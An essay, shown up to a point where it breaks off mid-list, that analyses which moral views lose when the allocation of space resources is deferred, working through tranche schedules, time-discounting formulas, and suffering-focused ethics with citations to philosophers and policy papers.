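# Which moral views lose when the division of future resources is deferred

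## How deferral works and what counts as losing from it

Almost all the matter and energy that people could ever use lies outside the solar system, and nobody owns it yet. If technology brings those resources within reach, some process will settle who controls them: an agreement among governments, a market, a vote, or a race in which whoever arrives first keeps what they find. There is a small literature, much of it very recent, on which process would be best. One recurring answer is to wait, handing out a small part of the resources at first, or none, and holding back the rest until people have had time to think about what it should be used for.

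Waiting hurts some moral views more than others. A view here means a moral position about what makes the future go well, together with the people who hold it and would claim resources in its name. Someone who thinks a happy life counts the same in the next century as in a million years can accept a long delay fairly easily, but it is much harder to accept for someone whose first concern is people in pain today, because those people will die before it ends.

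### Why some people propose to wait

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the idea its best-known form in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, then take its time to work out which future it wants, and only afterwards build it. He named the middle stage the Long Reflection. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* notes that he never meant this as an exact plan, and that nobody could really halt everything else for a thousand years to do philosophy.

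The essay's main argument draws on past mistakes. Had people settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Earlier societies also believed that they had got past serious moral error, so the same belief today is weak evidence that we have. The essay also argues from moral theory. According to the essay, if pleasure is what matters and settlers devote a galaxy to satisfying desires instead, they forgo nearly all the value they could have had. Acting on the wrong theory could even do harm. The total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, might favour filling space with enormous numbers of barely happy minds. On a critical-level view, a life improves an outcome only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and each of those barely happy lives makes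 things worse. The essay maintains that none of this requires an objective moral truth, because careful thought can also improve choices by a person's own standards.

People may want to defer the division because they fear making a mistake permanent, as well as because they want time to think. Columbus came back from his first voyage in March 1493, and within 15 months Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line that split the non-Christian world between them. *Carving up the future* points out that they did so without maps, based on a single trip to the Caribbean, and before anyone had established that there was a new continent. Brazilians speak Portuguese because of where the line fell. The essay warns that governments and AI companies could settle the long-term future just as quickly and with as little knowledge. The analogy illustrates the danger of haste well, but it gives weaker support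 for delay alone, because the people who already lived in the Americas had no part in the negotiation, and a treaty signed fifty years later with excellent maps could still have left them out.

Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. Its paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) includes the allocation of resources in space among the events that could fix the distribution of power or values more or less for good. The paper distinguishes between changing when such an event happens and trying to improve what it fixes in place. Deferral changes the timing, though its supporters hope it will also improve the result.

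One reader who commented on *For A Deep Reflection* wanted reflection to continue alongside expansion, for two reasons. First, humanity would lose everything if it died out while reflecting, which puts some limit on how long reflection should take. Second, long chains of reasoning tend to go wrong when nobody checks them against the world, including in ethics, so trying things out may teach more than further thought on Earth. These are good objections to holding back all resources, but they are much weaker against holding back most of them, since a modest first instalment could provide both a refuge from disaster on Earth and somewhere to experiment.

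The case for reflection also supports a shorter wait than Ord's phrase "Long Reflection" suggests. Once AI can do most intellectual work, a few years of assisted thought might achieve more than people could in a thousand, which is why the essay prefers "Deep" to "Long". The same reader doubts this and expects reflection to run at human speed. Even at that speed, the need for time to think could hardly explain a wait of a million years. A scheme with dates that far off needs a further reason, such as giving later people a say or leaving room to correct earlier people's mistakes.

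### Dividing later and delivering later

Discussions of "waiting" tend to conflate two kinds of deferral. Under *deferred division*, nobody's share is settled until later. Under *deferred delivery*, the claimants settle their shares now and receive the resources later.

Suppose a father leaves money to his two daughters. He could give each of them half and have a trustee pay it out in twenty years. Or he could have the trustee hold the whole sum for twenty years and then let a family council decide how to divide it. A daughter who needs an operation this year suffers under either plan. A daughter who can easily wait, but who has quarrelled with most of her relatives, is safe under the first plan, but under the second the council could well give her less than half.

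The same distinction applies in space. If ten movements agree today that each owns a tenth of a star cluster, but that nobody may build there for a thousand years, they have deferred delivery. If they agree only to leave the cluster alone for a thousand years, after which an assembly will assign the stars, they have deferred division.

Deferred delivery hurts views for which the timing of a benefit matters. Other views lose nothing, provided that the resources are still there and the promise still holds. Under deferred division, any view may lose followers before the decision, its rivals may multiply, and the assembly may change its rules. But a young movement that expects to win people over might well prefer the assembly's decision in a thousand years to a tenth of the stars today.

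Deferring the division of resources usually means deferring their delivery too, since people will rarely build on a star before they know whose it is. But delivery can easily be deferred without deferring division, because the movements can settle who gets each star and still agree not to touch any of them until later. A settled share also gives its holder a *claim*, a recognised right to receive resources later, which the holder may be able to sell if the rules allow. No one has such a claim to sell until the division is settled.

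Either arrangement needs some form of *escrow*, in which a third party controls the resources until a stated date or until a condition is met. A bank or a court can do this on Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains that escrow is much harder between galaxies because, if someone conquers a galaxy that belongs to others, the neighbours may need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. A system that relies on punishing offenders afterwards will therefore fail. Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person. The AI would enforce a short set of universal rules in the colony and stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of itself.

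Forethought concedes that such a code would itself be a lock-in, and accepts that people may have to delay the probes until they have reflected on what it should contain. Any long deferral raises the same problem, because people must first settle who guards the reserve and by what rules. A view that fares badly under those rules loses from the first day, regardless of when the resources are released.

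### The schemes on offer

The most specific schedule is linked to *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project's long scenario in which humanity delays the development of superintelligence until 2040. The scenario has a supplement on the governance of space. According to a critic of the scenario's epilogue about life afterwards, the supplement suggests releasing a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, "and so on". Each portion is a *tranche*, a part of a total with its own release date.

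The AI Futures Project seems only weakly committed to the schedule. It does stand behind the scenario as a whole, calling Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction. But its website lists the space supplement under "Speculative Analysis", apart from the policies that make up the plan. The one sentence that Forethought quotes from the supplement, on enforcing property rights, is also tentative, offering only what "might be" one way to do it. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors explained that the epilogue sketches concrete solutions for the sake of being concrete, and that in practice people should by then mostly leave such problems to AIs. The staged release is best read as an option that the group thought worth writing down. The critic's summary also leaves unclear whether claimants would settle their shares of the later tranches at the outset or only when each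 date arrives, so the schedule could defer either the delivery of resources or their division.

The epilogue itself seems to work differently, by settling shares immediately. A commenter on *AI 2040* describes it as giving everyone tickets that amount, in expectation, to a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Owners would still have to wait to use their shares, but because of distance rather than policy. The owner of a galaxy ten million light-years away cannot do anything with it for at least ten million years.

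The critic objects that tradable tickets would turn the distribution of wealth when advanced AI arrives into a permanent distribution of galaxies. The critic would rather allocate only the region within 1,000 light-years now, and leave each successive shell, 1,000 light-years thick, to a future competition or civic process. People could then repair a faulty process between rounds, which they could not do after a single final allocation. The critic grants that people who had used their early winnings to enhance their own abilities would have an advantage in later rounds, and that the rules would have to adjust for it.

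Deferring division by distance instead of by date can add almost nothing to the delay in delivery, because no ship can reach a star 1,500 light-years away in less than 1,500 years. If ships may set out before anyone knows who will own their destination, an assembly could spend a thousand years deciding how to divide the second region without delaying anyone's use of it. The shells are also very unequal in size. If stars filled space evenly, the first shell would hold seven times as much as the central region, and the next would hold nineteen times as much as the central region. The part that people divide now would be a tiny fraction of the whole, far below the tenth that the calendar schedule releases at the start.

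Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes a more general approach called "explicitly temporary commitments". Any major new law or institution would lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renewed it. Forethought considers this especially suitable where nobody is yet wise enough to judge what the right decision is, such as how to use space resources. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument much earlier, telling James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

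Forethought's practical precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements. Five years later they began to negotiate definitive ones, which came into force four years after that. Making the first deal temporary helped to bring in countries other than the United States, presumably because they found it easier to accept terms they could soon reopen. Intelsat shows that states will sign interim terms and can later replace them. But it covers only nine years and a satellite network, so it is little evidence of whether a promise to reopen a division of galaxies would hold for a thousand years.

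A lapsing law also differs from a release schedule in that it reopens the whole arrangement, including what people have already received under it, whereas each date on a schedule releases a new portion and leaves the earlier ones in place. Reopening a voting rule is easy enough, but reopening the allocation of a star is much harder once someone has spent twenty years turning it into computers and habitats, because a new law cannot restore the energy already used. Temporary commitments therefore work better for the rule that guards a reserve than for the allocation of things that people use up.

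Forethought notes that the period could also be measured in "subjective" time, with the law expiring after a certain amount of computation instead of a certain number of years. If thinking speeds up, the law would expire sooner. People whose moral views count delay in calendar years as a loss would have reason to prefer this measure.

The simplest form of deferral is a moratorium. Forethought mentions an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, and its 2025 essay adds several ways to limit one. The ban could apply only beyond the solar system, make travel there conditional on international agreement, or allow only voyages with a verified scientific purpose. It could also take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A moratorium allocates no initial share of resources, so a view that needs something early gets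 nothing from it.

Forethought itself thinks the world will probably not choose to delay the acquisition of space resources, and suspects that settlement may start only a few years after people see it coming.

### Three ways to measure a loss

Whether a view loses under these schemes depends heavily on what we compare with what it gets. Three comparisons matter here.

The *loss from waiting* is how much less a view receives on the schedule than if it got the same share all at once at the start, measured by the view's own moral standards. If a tenth of the resources would be worth 100 by those standards when handed over today, and 30 when spread over the schedule, the loss is 70%. This comparison isolates the effect of timing most cleanly under deferred delivery, where the share is fixed. Under deferred division, the eventual share may differ from the one the view would have received today.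 The total loss then combines the effect of delay with the gain or loss from a changed share, and calculating the two separately helps.

The *relative loss* compares a view with the other views on the same schedule. Each view's loss is expressed as a percentage of what that view would have had without the delay. This allows comparisons between views that have no common unit of value, such as the total view and a suffering-focused view, which puts reducing suffering before creating happiness. If one view keeps 95% and another keeps 10%, the schedule treats them very differently, even though both receive the same stars on the same dates.

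One weakness of percentages is that they also depend on how much a view's holders want. Forethought discusses views on which the value of the future has an upper limit. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all wonderfully happy, which by ordinary intuitions already has a large part of the value that any future could have. Someone with a view like that might get nearly everything they want from the first tranche. Their percentage loss would then be close to zero, however long the rest took to arrive and however patient they were. The people with most at stake in the later tranches are those for whom twice the resources are always about twice as good.

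The *loss against no scheme* compares the schedule with what would happen if nobody agreed on one. This is the hardest comparison to make because it requires a forecast. Forethought thinks it reasonably likely that the default would be "seizers keepers", in which whichever country or company grabs the resources first holds them indefinitely. The total available might also shrink. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought describes a race in which settlers burn up much of what they find to push more probes closer to the speed of light. It says the amount of waste is unclear, but thinks that in the worst case it could use up much of the possible value. For a view with a small chance of winning such a race, the comparison depends on its attitude to risk. If value on that view rises in strict proportion to resources, a one-in-ten chance of everything is as good as a certain tenth. If the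 first few stars matter most, the certain tenth is better.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the measures can differ. A scheme divides a hundred star systems between the followers of two views, giving each group 25 systems now and 25 in a century. The urgent view gives no weight to anything that happens more than fifty years from now. The patient view is time-neutral, which means it gives equal benefits equal weight whenever they occur. Without the scheme, both groups would race to claim systems at once, and the patient view's followers would take 95 and leave five because they own most of the rockets.

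| Measure | Urgent view | Patient view |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from waiting | Loses half: 25 systems that count, instead of 50 | Loses nothing: 50 either way |
| Relative loss | Keeps 50% while the patient view keeps 100% | Does better than the urgent view |
| Loss against no scheme | Gains: 25 systems that count, instead of 5 | Loses: 50 systems, instead of 95 |

The urgent view is the only loser when measured by the loss from waiting or by the relative loss. Compared with having no scheme, however, the patient view is the loser. It gives up nearly half of what it would have seized, while the urgent view ends up with five times as much as it would have had. The loss from waiting and the relative loss can also give different results. If the patient view became as urgent as its rival, each would lose half by waiting, and the relative loss would disappear even though the urgent view was no better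 off than before.

The measures are relevant to different decisions. Followers of the urgent view can consistently join this scheme and object to its dates, since they have good reason to do each. Followers of the patient view have no objection to the dates but may still refuse to join, and because they own the rockets, their refusal could make the scheme fail. A finding that a view "loses" from deferral is therefore of little use unless we know what deferral is being compared with.

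### A worked schedule: ten tranches

Calculating these losses requires definite dates, but the schedule in the *AI 2040* supplement, as the critic reports it, gives only the first three. The example that follows fills in the rest. It divides the total into ten equal tranches. The first goes out in year 0, when the scheme begins, and the second in year 100. Each later date is ten times the one before, so the last tranche goes out in year 10 billion.

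The tenfold spacing is an interpretation of "and so on". It continues the step from a century to a millennium, but the phrase could also mean one tranche in every further millennium, which would put the last in year 8,000. Under the tenfold reading, seven of the ten tranches come after year 8,000, and the last comes after more than twice the present age of the Earth. The two readings are equally bad for a view whose concern for the future ends within a human lifetime, but they have very different results for one whose concern fades over tens of thousands of years.

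Each of the *n* views receives 1/*n* of every tranche. All of them get the same resources on the same dates, so any difference in loss comes from what the views care about. In the basic version, they settle these shares in year 0, so this is deferred delivery. Deferred division applies when a view's share of the later tranches can change from 1/*n*. Each view values resources in proportion to their amount, nobody sells a claim, and the reserve stays the same size until it is distributed. This leaves out the starlight that is wasted and the galaxies that drift out of reach in the meantime.

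One more piece of notation is enough to express the loss from waiting. Let *w*(*t*) be the weight that a view gives to resources it receives in year *t*, compared with the same resources in year 0, so that *w*(0) = 1. The fraction of its share's value that the view keeps is then the average of its ten weights:

fraction kept = [*w*(0) + *w*(100) + *w*(1,000) + … + *w*(10,000,000,000)] / 10

The loss from waiting is one minus this fraction, and the relative loss is found by comparing the fractions of two views. The number of claimants does not affect the fraction, because a view with a hundredth of the total and a view with half of it keep the same fraction if their weights are the same. Calculating the loss against no scheme also requires the value of what the view would have obtained without an agreement, which cannot be worked out from any schedule.

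## Views that discount the future

A view with *pure time preference* gives a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. In the simplest version, the weight falls by the same proportion every year. If the *discount rate* is *r*, a benefit *t* years away has weight *w*(*t*) = e^(−*rt*). At 1% a year, resources that arrive in a century count for 37% as much as they would today, and those that arrive in a millennium count for about 1/22,000 as much.

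These weights go straight into the formula for the ten-tranche schedule. At 1% a year:

fraction kept = [1 + e^(−1) + e^(−10) + e^(−100) + …] / 10 = [1 + 0.3679 + 0.00005 + …] / 10 ≈ 13.7%

Nearly all of this comes from the first two tranches. Other rates give the following results, ignoring any physical losses during the wait.

| Discount rate per year | Weight in year 100 | Weight in year 1,000 | Fraction of value kept |
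|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.050 | almost 0 | 10.5% |
| 1% | 0.368 | 0.00005 | 13.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.905 | 0.368 | 22.7% |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Every view keeps at least 10% of the value of its share, because the first tranche arrives immediately. A view that discounts at 0.1% a year keeps only about twice as much as one that discounts at 3%, even though its rate is thirty times lower. Most of the dates are ten times as far off as the one before, so cutting the rate to a tenth adds only roughly one more tranche that retains much value for the view. To keep half the value of its share, a view would need a rate below 0.0002% a year.

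The other reading of the schedule, with one tranche in every further millennium, hardly helps the more impatient views. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the fraction kept is still 13.7%, but at 0.01% it rises from 33% to 72%.

The rates economists argue about all imply severe losses. As Mogensen recounts in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, William Nordhaus used 1.5% a year in his work on climate change, which would leave a view with 12.2% on this schedule. Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, but only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, because he thought pure time preference indefensible. The distinction matters because extinction would deprive every view of its later tranches, whereas pure time preference makes only some views lose.

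### Reasons for caring less about later people

Most philosophers think the only defensible discount rate is zero. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of discounting in 1928, attributed time preference to weak imagination. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, replies with a thought experiment. A woman will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 people in seventy years. She can stop only one. Many people told Lloyd that she should save the 5,000. Weak imagination explains their answer poorly, because both towns are full of strangers and we can suppose that life in them is much the same.

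Survey evidence on whether people discount future lives is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, the median respondent thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. Yet 64% said that a death from pollution next year and one a hundred years from now were equally bad. Lloyd thinks these answers are compatible, because someone can regard two deaths as equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. He also warns against drawing firm conclusions from one study.

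The duty to family is a more familiar reason to favour some people over others. Mogensen (2022) defends what he calls "discounting for kinship". The next generation are our children and the one after that our grandchildren. If we may favour close relatives over distant ones, we may give each later generation somewhat less weight than the one before. An obvious objection is that most future people will not be my descendants or yours. Mogensen answers that the living can have reasons together that none of them has alone. Suppose a mother and a father who are strangers to each other can together save two of three drowning people: her son, his daughter and somebody neither of them knows. Each parent has a special reason to save only one of the three, but together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, everyone now alive can together regard the whole next generation as their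 children.

This fits a decision humanity makes as a whole, such as whether to adopt a release schedule. It fits less well once the resources have been divided, because a movement that holds a tenth of a star cluster is only part of humanity, and most later people will again be strangers to it.

The communitarian philosopher Avner de-Shalit appeals to community instead of kinship. As Lloyd summarises the argument, people should give priority to those nearer in time to the extent that they are more likely to belong to the same moral community. Both arguments use time as a proxy, one for kinship and the other for community. A movement that kept its culture intact for ten thousand years would have little reason of this kind to discount its own members at the end of that period, so it would lose much less by waiting.

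Lloyd tries to show that time itself matters morally. He starts from the fact that nobody can affect the past, or affect anything sooner than light could reach it. He calls the part of the universe that a person can still influence their "region of moral concern". The woman in the bunker shares nearly all of hers with the people in the nearer town. When the missile is due to hit the later town, the people there will no longer be able to affect the intervening seventy years. Lloyd suggests that facing the same possible duties is a relationship between people, and that it strengthens what they owe each other, as friendship does.

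I find it hard to see why merely possible duties should create such a bond, and

Beard and Kaczmarek support the point with an example in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. If people alive today had owned slaves, they would have owed them reparations, a duty that future people could not share. It would be absurd if that possibility alone strengthened what these people owe one another. Lloyd's argument also covers only beings who can have duties themselves, so a movement that wants stars for the sake of animals could not use it to justify discounting the future.

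Beard and Kaczmarek offer a different argument, based on fairness between earlier and later people. People alive now can help both their contemporaries and their successors, but future people cannot help anyone alive now. They compare this to a mining accident in which injured miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, and rescuers can crawl from A to B but not back. If every rescuer gives equal weight to every miner, the miners in B get more help in total, because rescuers from both shafts can reach them. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that the rescuers in A should favour the miners in A. On their account, each person should receive the same total care from everyone else, which requires earlier people to favour one another.

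Beard and Kaczmarek also worry about how much earlier people would have to give up. An early investment has longer to grow, so it is often cheapest for earlier people to provide for later ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that if a sacrifice by the first generation brings even a small benefit to every later generation without end, almost any sacrifice seems worth making. Beard and Kaczmarek think it unfair to ask this of people merely because they come first. They propose that present people should bear a cost for the future only if the benefit exceeds what the same amount would have yielded at the long-term interest rate.

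This argument applies only partly to a reserve of stars. Holding the stars back is a sacrifice by earlier people for later ones, which is what Beard and Kaczmarek want to limit. But they assume that later people can look after each other, and later people cannot do that with galaxies that the first generation has used up.

### The case against

Derek Parfit's appendix on discounting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the best-known case against the practice, and his article with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), repeats its discussion of kinship. Parfit usually accepts that a consideration matters but denies that it has much to do with time. If later people will probably be richer, that is a reason to give less weight to benefits for the rich. Some later people will still be poor, and it would be wrong to count them for less because their contemporaries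 are richer. If the future may never happen, we should include that probability when we calculate expected benefits, but count the benefits themselves in full.

In reply to the point about wealth, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that someone has to pay for helping the future poor. Rich Victorians could have helped people who are poor today only at a heavy cost to themselves, while today's billionaires could do it at little cost. This seems right as long as growth continues. If someone expects later generations to be poorer than we are, the same concern for equality could give later benefits more weight than present ones, and such a view would gain from the schedule.

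Parfit argued that special relationships, such as kinship, make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this implausible, since most people think it is worse to divert a runaway trolley onto your own child than onto a stranger. The philosopher Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time cannot make them more deserving or their needs more pressing. Mogensen agrees, but replies that he cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that she has a higher moral status.

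That answer supports partiality by people alive now, but not by a trustee who is supposed to serve people born at every date, because the trustee is equally related to all of them.

The Crooked Timber blog post *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) argues that discounting is a problem even over short periods. Because generations overlap, any rule that discounts for time also gives unequal weight to the welfare of people who are alive together. If we care about whole lifetimes and discount at 3% a year, the welfare of people over fifty counts about twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Few parents would accept that, and duties to one's children can hardly justify it.

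### Weights that keep falling and weights that level off

Exponential discounting reduces the weight of a benefit by a fixed proportion every year, so any benefit eventually counts for almost nothing. Lloyd rejects it for this reason, even though he defends time preference. With a discount rate of 1% a year, saving one person today becomes better than saving a billion people in the future when those people are more than about 2,070 years away, which is well before the fourth tranche.

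Lloyd argues that the weight must instead level off above zero, because special obligations add to a general duty to help anyone, and that duty remains after they fade. A weight based on kinship must also level off, since, as Parfit pointed out, a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this. He calculates that discounting at 1.5% for 500 years would be justified only if we valued a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive. In the working-paper version, he suggests that the weight should never drop below 1/500. De-Shalit's argument from community presumably has a similar limit, since people outside a community still count for something.

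Beard and Kaczmarek do not specify a discount curve. Their interest-rate test would produce exponential discounting if interest rates stayed constant, but they also maintain that we have strong reasons to prevent human extinction even if we discount the future.

The main argument for a constant discount rate is consistency. The comparison between two dates then depends only on the gap between them, so a plan that looks best today will still look best later unless somebody learns something new. Mogensen doubts that societies need this kind of consistency. Two people can hold opposite beliefs without either being inconsistent, and a society in the year 3000 will consist of entirely different people from ours, with children of their own.

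If a view's weight on the future levels off, the protection this gives the view depends on the level at which the weight settles. The table below assumes that the weight starts at 1 and falls exponentially towards a floor *f*, following *w*(*t*) = *f* + (1 − *f*)e^(−*rt*).

| Initial rate of decline | No floor | Floor of 1/500 | Floor of 1/5 | Floor of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.5% | 10.7% | 28.4% | 55.2% |
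| 1% | 13.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.1% | 22.7% | 22.9% | 38.2% | 61.4% |

At a 1% discount rate, a floor of 1/5 more than doubles what a view keeps, but a floor of 1/500 makes almost no difference. A floor may therefore do little to help the views that Mogensen and Lloyd defend, since Lloyd thinks it could well be below 1/500. The views of Frederick's respondents would keep much more if their weights stopped falling early. Their median answer implies a weight of about 0.31 after a century, and a view whose weight stayed at that level would keep 38%.

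Even a very low floor affects whether a larger amount later could make up for a delay. On a view with a floor of 1/500, a little under 500 times as much in the year 10,000 would be enough. With a constant discount rate of 1%, it would take about 10^43 times as much, which nobody could ever supply.

### What happens if a trustee averages the views

A trustee who chooses release dates on behalf of several views might average the weights those views give to future benefits. Suppose the trustee counts two views equally, a patient one with a discount rate of 0% a year and an urgent one with a rate of 2%. The average weight of a benefit *t* years away is then [1 + e^(−0.02*t*)] / 2. At a hundred years this is 0.568, equivalent to a constant discount rate of 0.57% a year. At a thousand years it is 0.5, equivalent to a constant rate of 0.07%.

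The rate falls because the urgent view soon contributes almost nothing to the average. By year 1,000 it gives resources a weight of about two in a billion, so the trustee's comparison of later dates depends almost entirely on the patient view. In general, the effective rate approaches the lowest of the possible rates over a long enough period. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this result for a single person who is unsure which discount rate is right, as Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016) describe in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*.

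Averaging can make a schedule look much fairer than it is. On the ten-tranche schedule, the patient view keeps 100% and the urgent view keeps 11.4%. The trustee's average is 55.7%, which is far from both figures.

Weitzman's result depends on exponential discounting. Anchugina and colleagues show that it changes under hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + *ht*) and falls more and more slowly. The long-run value of *h* is then the harmonic mean of the individual values. If two views have values of 1% and 3%, the long-run value is 1.5% instead of 1%, and the more impatient view keeps some influence over the distant future.

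A trustee who averages will also be tempted to abandon the schedule. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that averaging different exponential discounters always produces *present bias*, which means growing more impatient about a choice as the earlier option gets closer. In their example, a couple, Constantine and Patience, choose between 10 units of happiness each today and 15 each tomorrow. Constantine gives tomorrow a weight of 0.5 and Patience gives it 0.8. Together they prefer today, by 20 to 19.5. But if both options are delayed by a day or more, they prefer to wait for the 15.

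The same thing can happen with a reserve. Suppose the trustee could release some resources in year 100, or wait until year 200 and release 30% more. From year 0, waiting looks better, because the average weight falls only from 0.568 to 0.509. But if the trustee recalculates in year 100, again giving the two views equal weight, immediate release has a weight of 1 and release a century later has 0.568. Waiting would now require a gain of 76%, so the trustee wants to release the resources at once.

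People who set up the schedule could foresee this and try to bind the trustee. Lloyd argues that doing so is not irrational. He imagines a man who founds a museum to support his wife's archaeology, knowing that he will one day be widowed and marry a cancer researcher. The man has good reason now to write a charter that stops him from diverting the money later, even though he will then have good reason to divert it. But a strict charter for a reserve would also stop later people from correcting mistakes in the schedule, and the chance to correct mistakes is one of the main reasons for deferring anything.

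Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, offers a way to avoid the problem. Jackson and Yariv assume that each person's weight in the group stays fixed and that everyone judges a common stream of consumption. In Alcalá's model, people pool their capital but consume separate amounts, and their weights change over time. Each period, the model multiplies each person's weight by their own discount factor, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The group can then keep to its plans without handing all the decisions to one member.

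If the trustee followed this rule, the urgent view's weight would fall from 50% to 12% in a century, and to about two parts in a billion in a millennium. The trustee would keep to the schedule, but only by effectively ignoring the urgent view. In Alcalá's model, the impatient members at least consume more of their share early on. Under a schedule that gives every view an equal part of every tranche, the urgent view would lose its influence without any compensation.

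If shares are settled at the start, each view can decide how to use its own without a common discount function. The views could also agree to trade the dates on which they receive resources, with those that discount the future more taking more of the early tranches.

### Whether discounters have a complaint

Views that discount the future give little weight to anything after the first few centuries. At a discount rate of 1%, the eight tranches from year 1,000 onwards add less than one part in 200,000 to the value of a view's share. The objection that discounters have no grounds to complain about a schedule that runs for ten billion years is therefore right about these late tranches.

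But the complaint is about year 0, when the view's holders would have received their whole share without the schedule and receive only a tenth with it. They object to being denied the other nine tenths when they could have used them. Their indifference to the distant future strengthens this objection, because later deliveries do little to make up for the loss.

The objection is better made on behalf of the view's present followers only. Lloyd measures distance in time from the moment of choice, so someone who holds his view in year 1,000 will give full weight to the tranche that arrives that year, and will be glad that nobody spent it earlier. The schedule moves resources from the view's present followers to its future ones. Present followers can still object, since they are being asked to agree and have reasons to favour people closer to them. But the objection is weaker if those reasons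 come from kinship. Mogensen thinks morality requires much less partiality towards close relatives than it permits, so people who discount on this basis could often accept a long wait without doing anything wrong by their own standards.

How much a discounter loses from deferral also depends on how much they could have used in year 0. The calculations so far treat resources as useful the moment they are released, but a galaxy ten million light-years away is worthless to someone who discounts at 1% a year, even if they own it today. In practice, a discounter loses early access to the solar system and the nearest stars. They would lose nearly as much as the table suggests if a schedule withheld nine tenths of those, but almost nothing if it withheld only distant galaxies.

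## Views that put the relief of present suffering first

A view can lose heavily from waiting even if it doesn't discount future suffering. Someone may believe that an hour of agony in the year 3000 is as bad as one today, and still refuse to leave a person in agony today so that two others can get relief later. Delay matters to someone with this view because the person who needs help now will no longer be there to receive it later.

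### Two views that start from the same case

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, urged reformers to fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease, and to leave the pursuit of happiness to private life. He wrote that people who suffer "here and now" have a claim to our help, and that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". On this *present-claims view*, benefiting someone else later does not satisfy the claim, just as paying a stranger does not settle a debt to a friend.

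The *least-suffering view* is time-neutral. Its followers want as little suffering as possible across all time, no matter whose it is.

People easily confuse these views because the same cases make both attractive. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, imagines walking past a house where someone is enduring torture that we could stop at no risk to ourselves. Hardly anything could matter more than stopping it. He then asks why it should matter who the victim is or how close they are to us, and so arrives at a concern for extreme suffering in general. Someone who reasons this way might walk past the house if they could use the time to prevent more torture elsewhere.

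Popper's essay also bears on the argument that we should wait because we need time to reflect. He objected to the idea that rational politics must begin by settling on an ideal society. He argued that people agree about the worst evils much more easily than about ideals, because they meet the evils every day. If he is right, the need for reflection is a reason to hold back the resources meant for building an ideal future, but hardly a reason to hold back relief, since people already know that evils such as torture are bad.

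### How waiting affects each view

On the ten-tranche schedule, the second tranche is released in year 100, when almost everyone who was suffering at the start will be dead. The present-claims view therefore gives the first tranche a weight of 1 and the others a weight of roughly 0, and keeps about 10% of the value of its share. This assumes that each extra star would relieve as much suffering as the one before, which is doubtful when the number of beneficiaries is fixed.

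The least-suffering view gives every tranche a weight of 1, so it loses nothing on its own share. It may even gain, because its followers also care how everyone else uses their shares, which the formula for the fraction kept leaves out. Vinding warns that expansion into space could multiply suffering by many orders of magnitude. If one in a hundred million of 10^32 people lived in extreme suffering and the rest lived very happily, 10^24 people would be in extreme suffering. He thinks this is probably too optimistic, and cites Daniel Deudney and Phil Torres, who expect settlements in space to end up in continual war.

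Suppose, with invented numbers, that the least-suffering view's share can prevent 100 units of suffering whenever it arrives. If the other views get their shares at once, careless settlers cause 500 units of suffering, but if those shares arrive after a long period of reflection, the settlers cause only 300. Deferral then cuts the net total from 400 to 200. But the wait might instead make the settlers more capable without making them kinder. If they then caused 700 units, deferral would raise the net total to 600. Vinding's warning supports limits on expansion more directly than it supports delay, since a schedule that eventually releases all the resources may only postpone the suffering.

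Writers who care most about suffering disagree about how far ahead to look. In *Should Altruists Focus on Reducing Short-Term or Far-Future Suffering?*, Brian Tomasik acknowledges that simple calculations favour the far future but gives many reasons to doubt them. He thinks research into priorities plausibly does more good than the Humane Slaughter Association, a charity that helps millions of animals in the short run, but he calls this "far from obvious". A supplement to the essay, *Should altruists prioritize the far future?*, distinguishes the share of expected suffering that lies more than a thousand years away from the share of an intervention's uncertain effects that lies that far away. Even if nearly all suffering lies in the far future, people might be unable to predict how a release date would change it.

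Someone who has no idea how to improve the distant future can't treat the supposed gain from deferral as a reason to defer. Vinding argues in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* that such a person can still have good grounds for reducing suffering, though he doubts that we are quite so ignorant.

### Moller's argument for delaying aid

Time-neutrality can have uncomfortable results even when the only question is how to help the poor. Dan Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, set out an argument for delaying aid that he wanted to explain rather than vindicate. It has five premises:

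1. Future lives count as much as present lives, and preventing a future death is as important as preventing one now.
2. For the foreseeable future, there will be people in poor countries whose lives aid could save.
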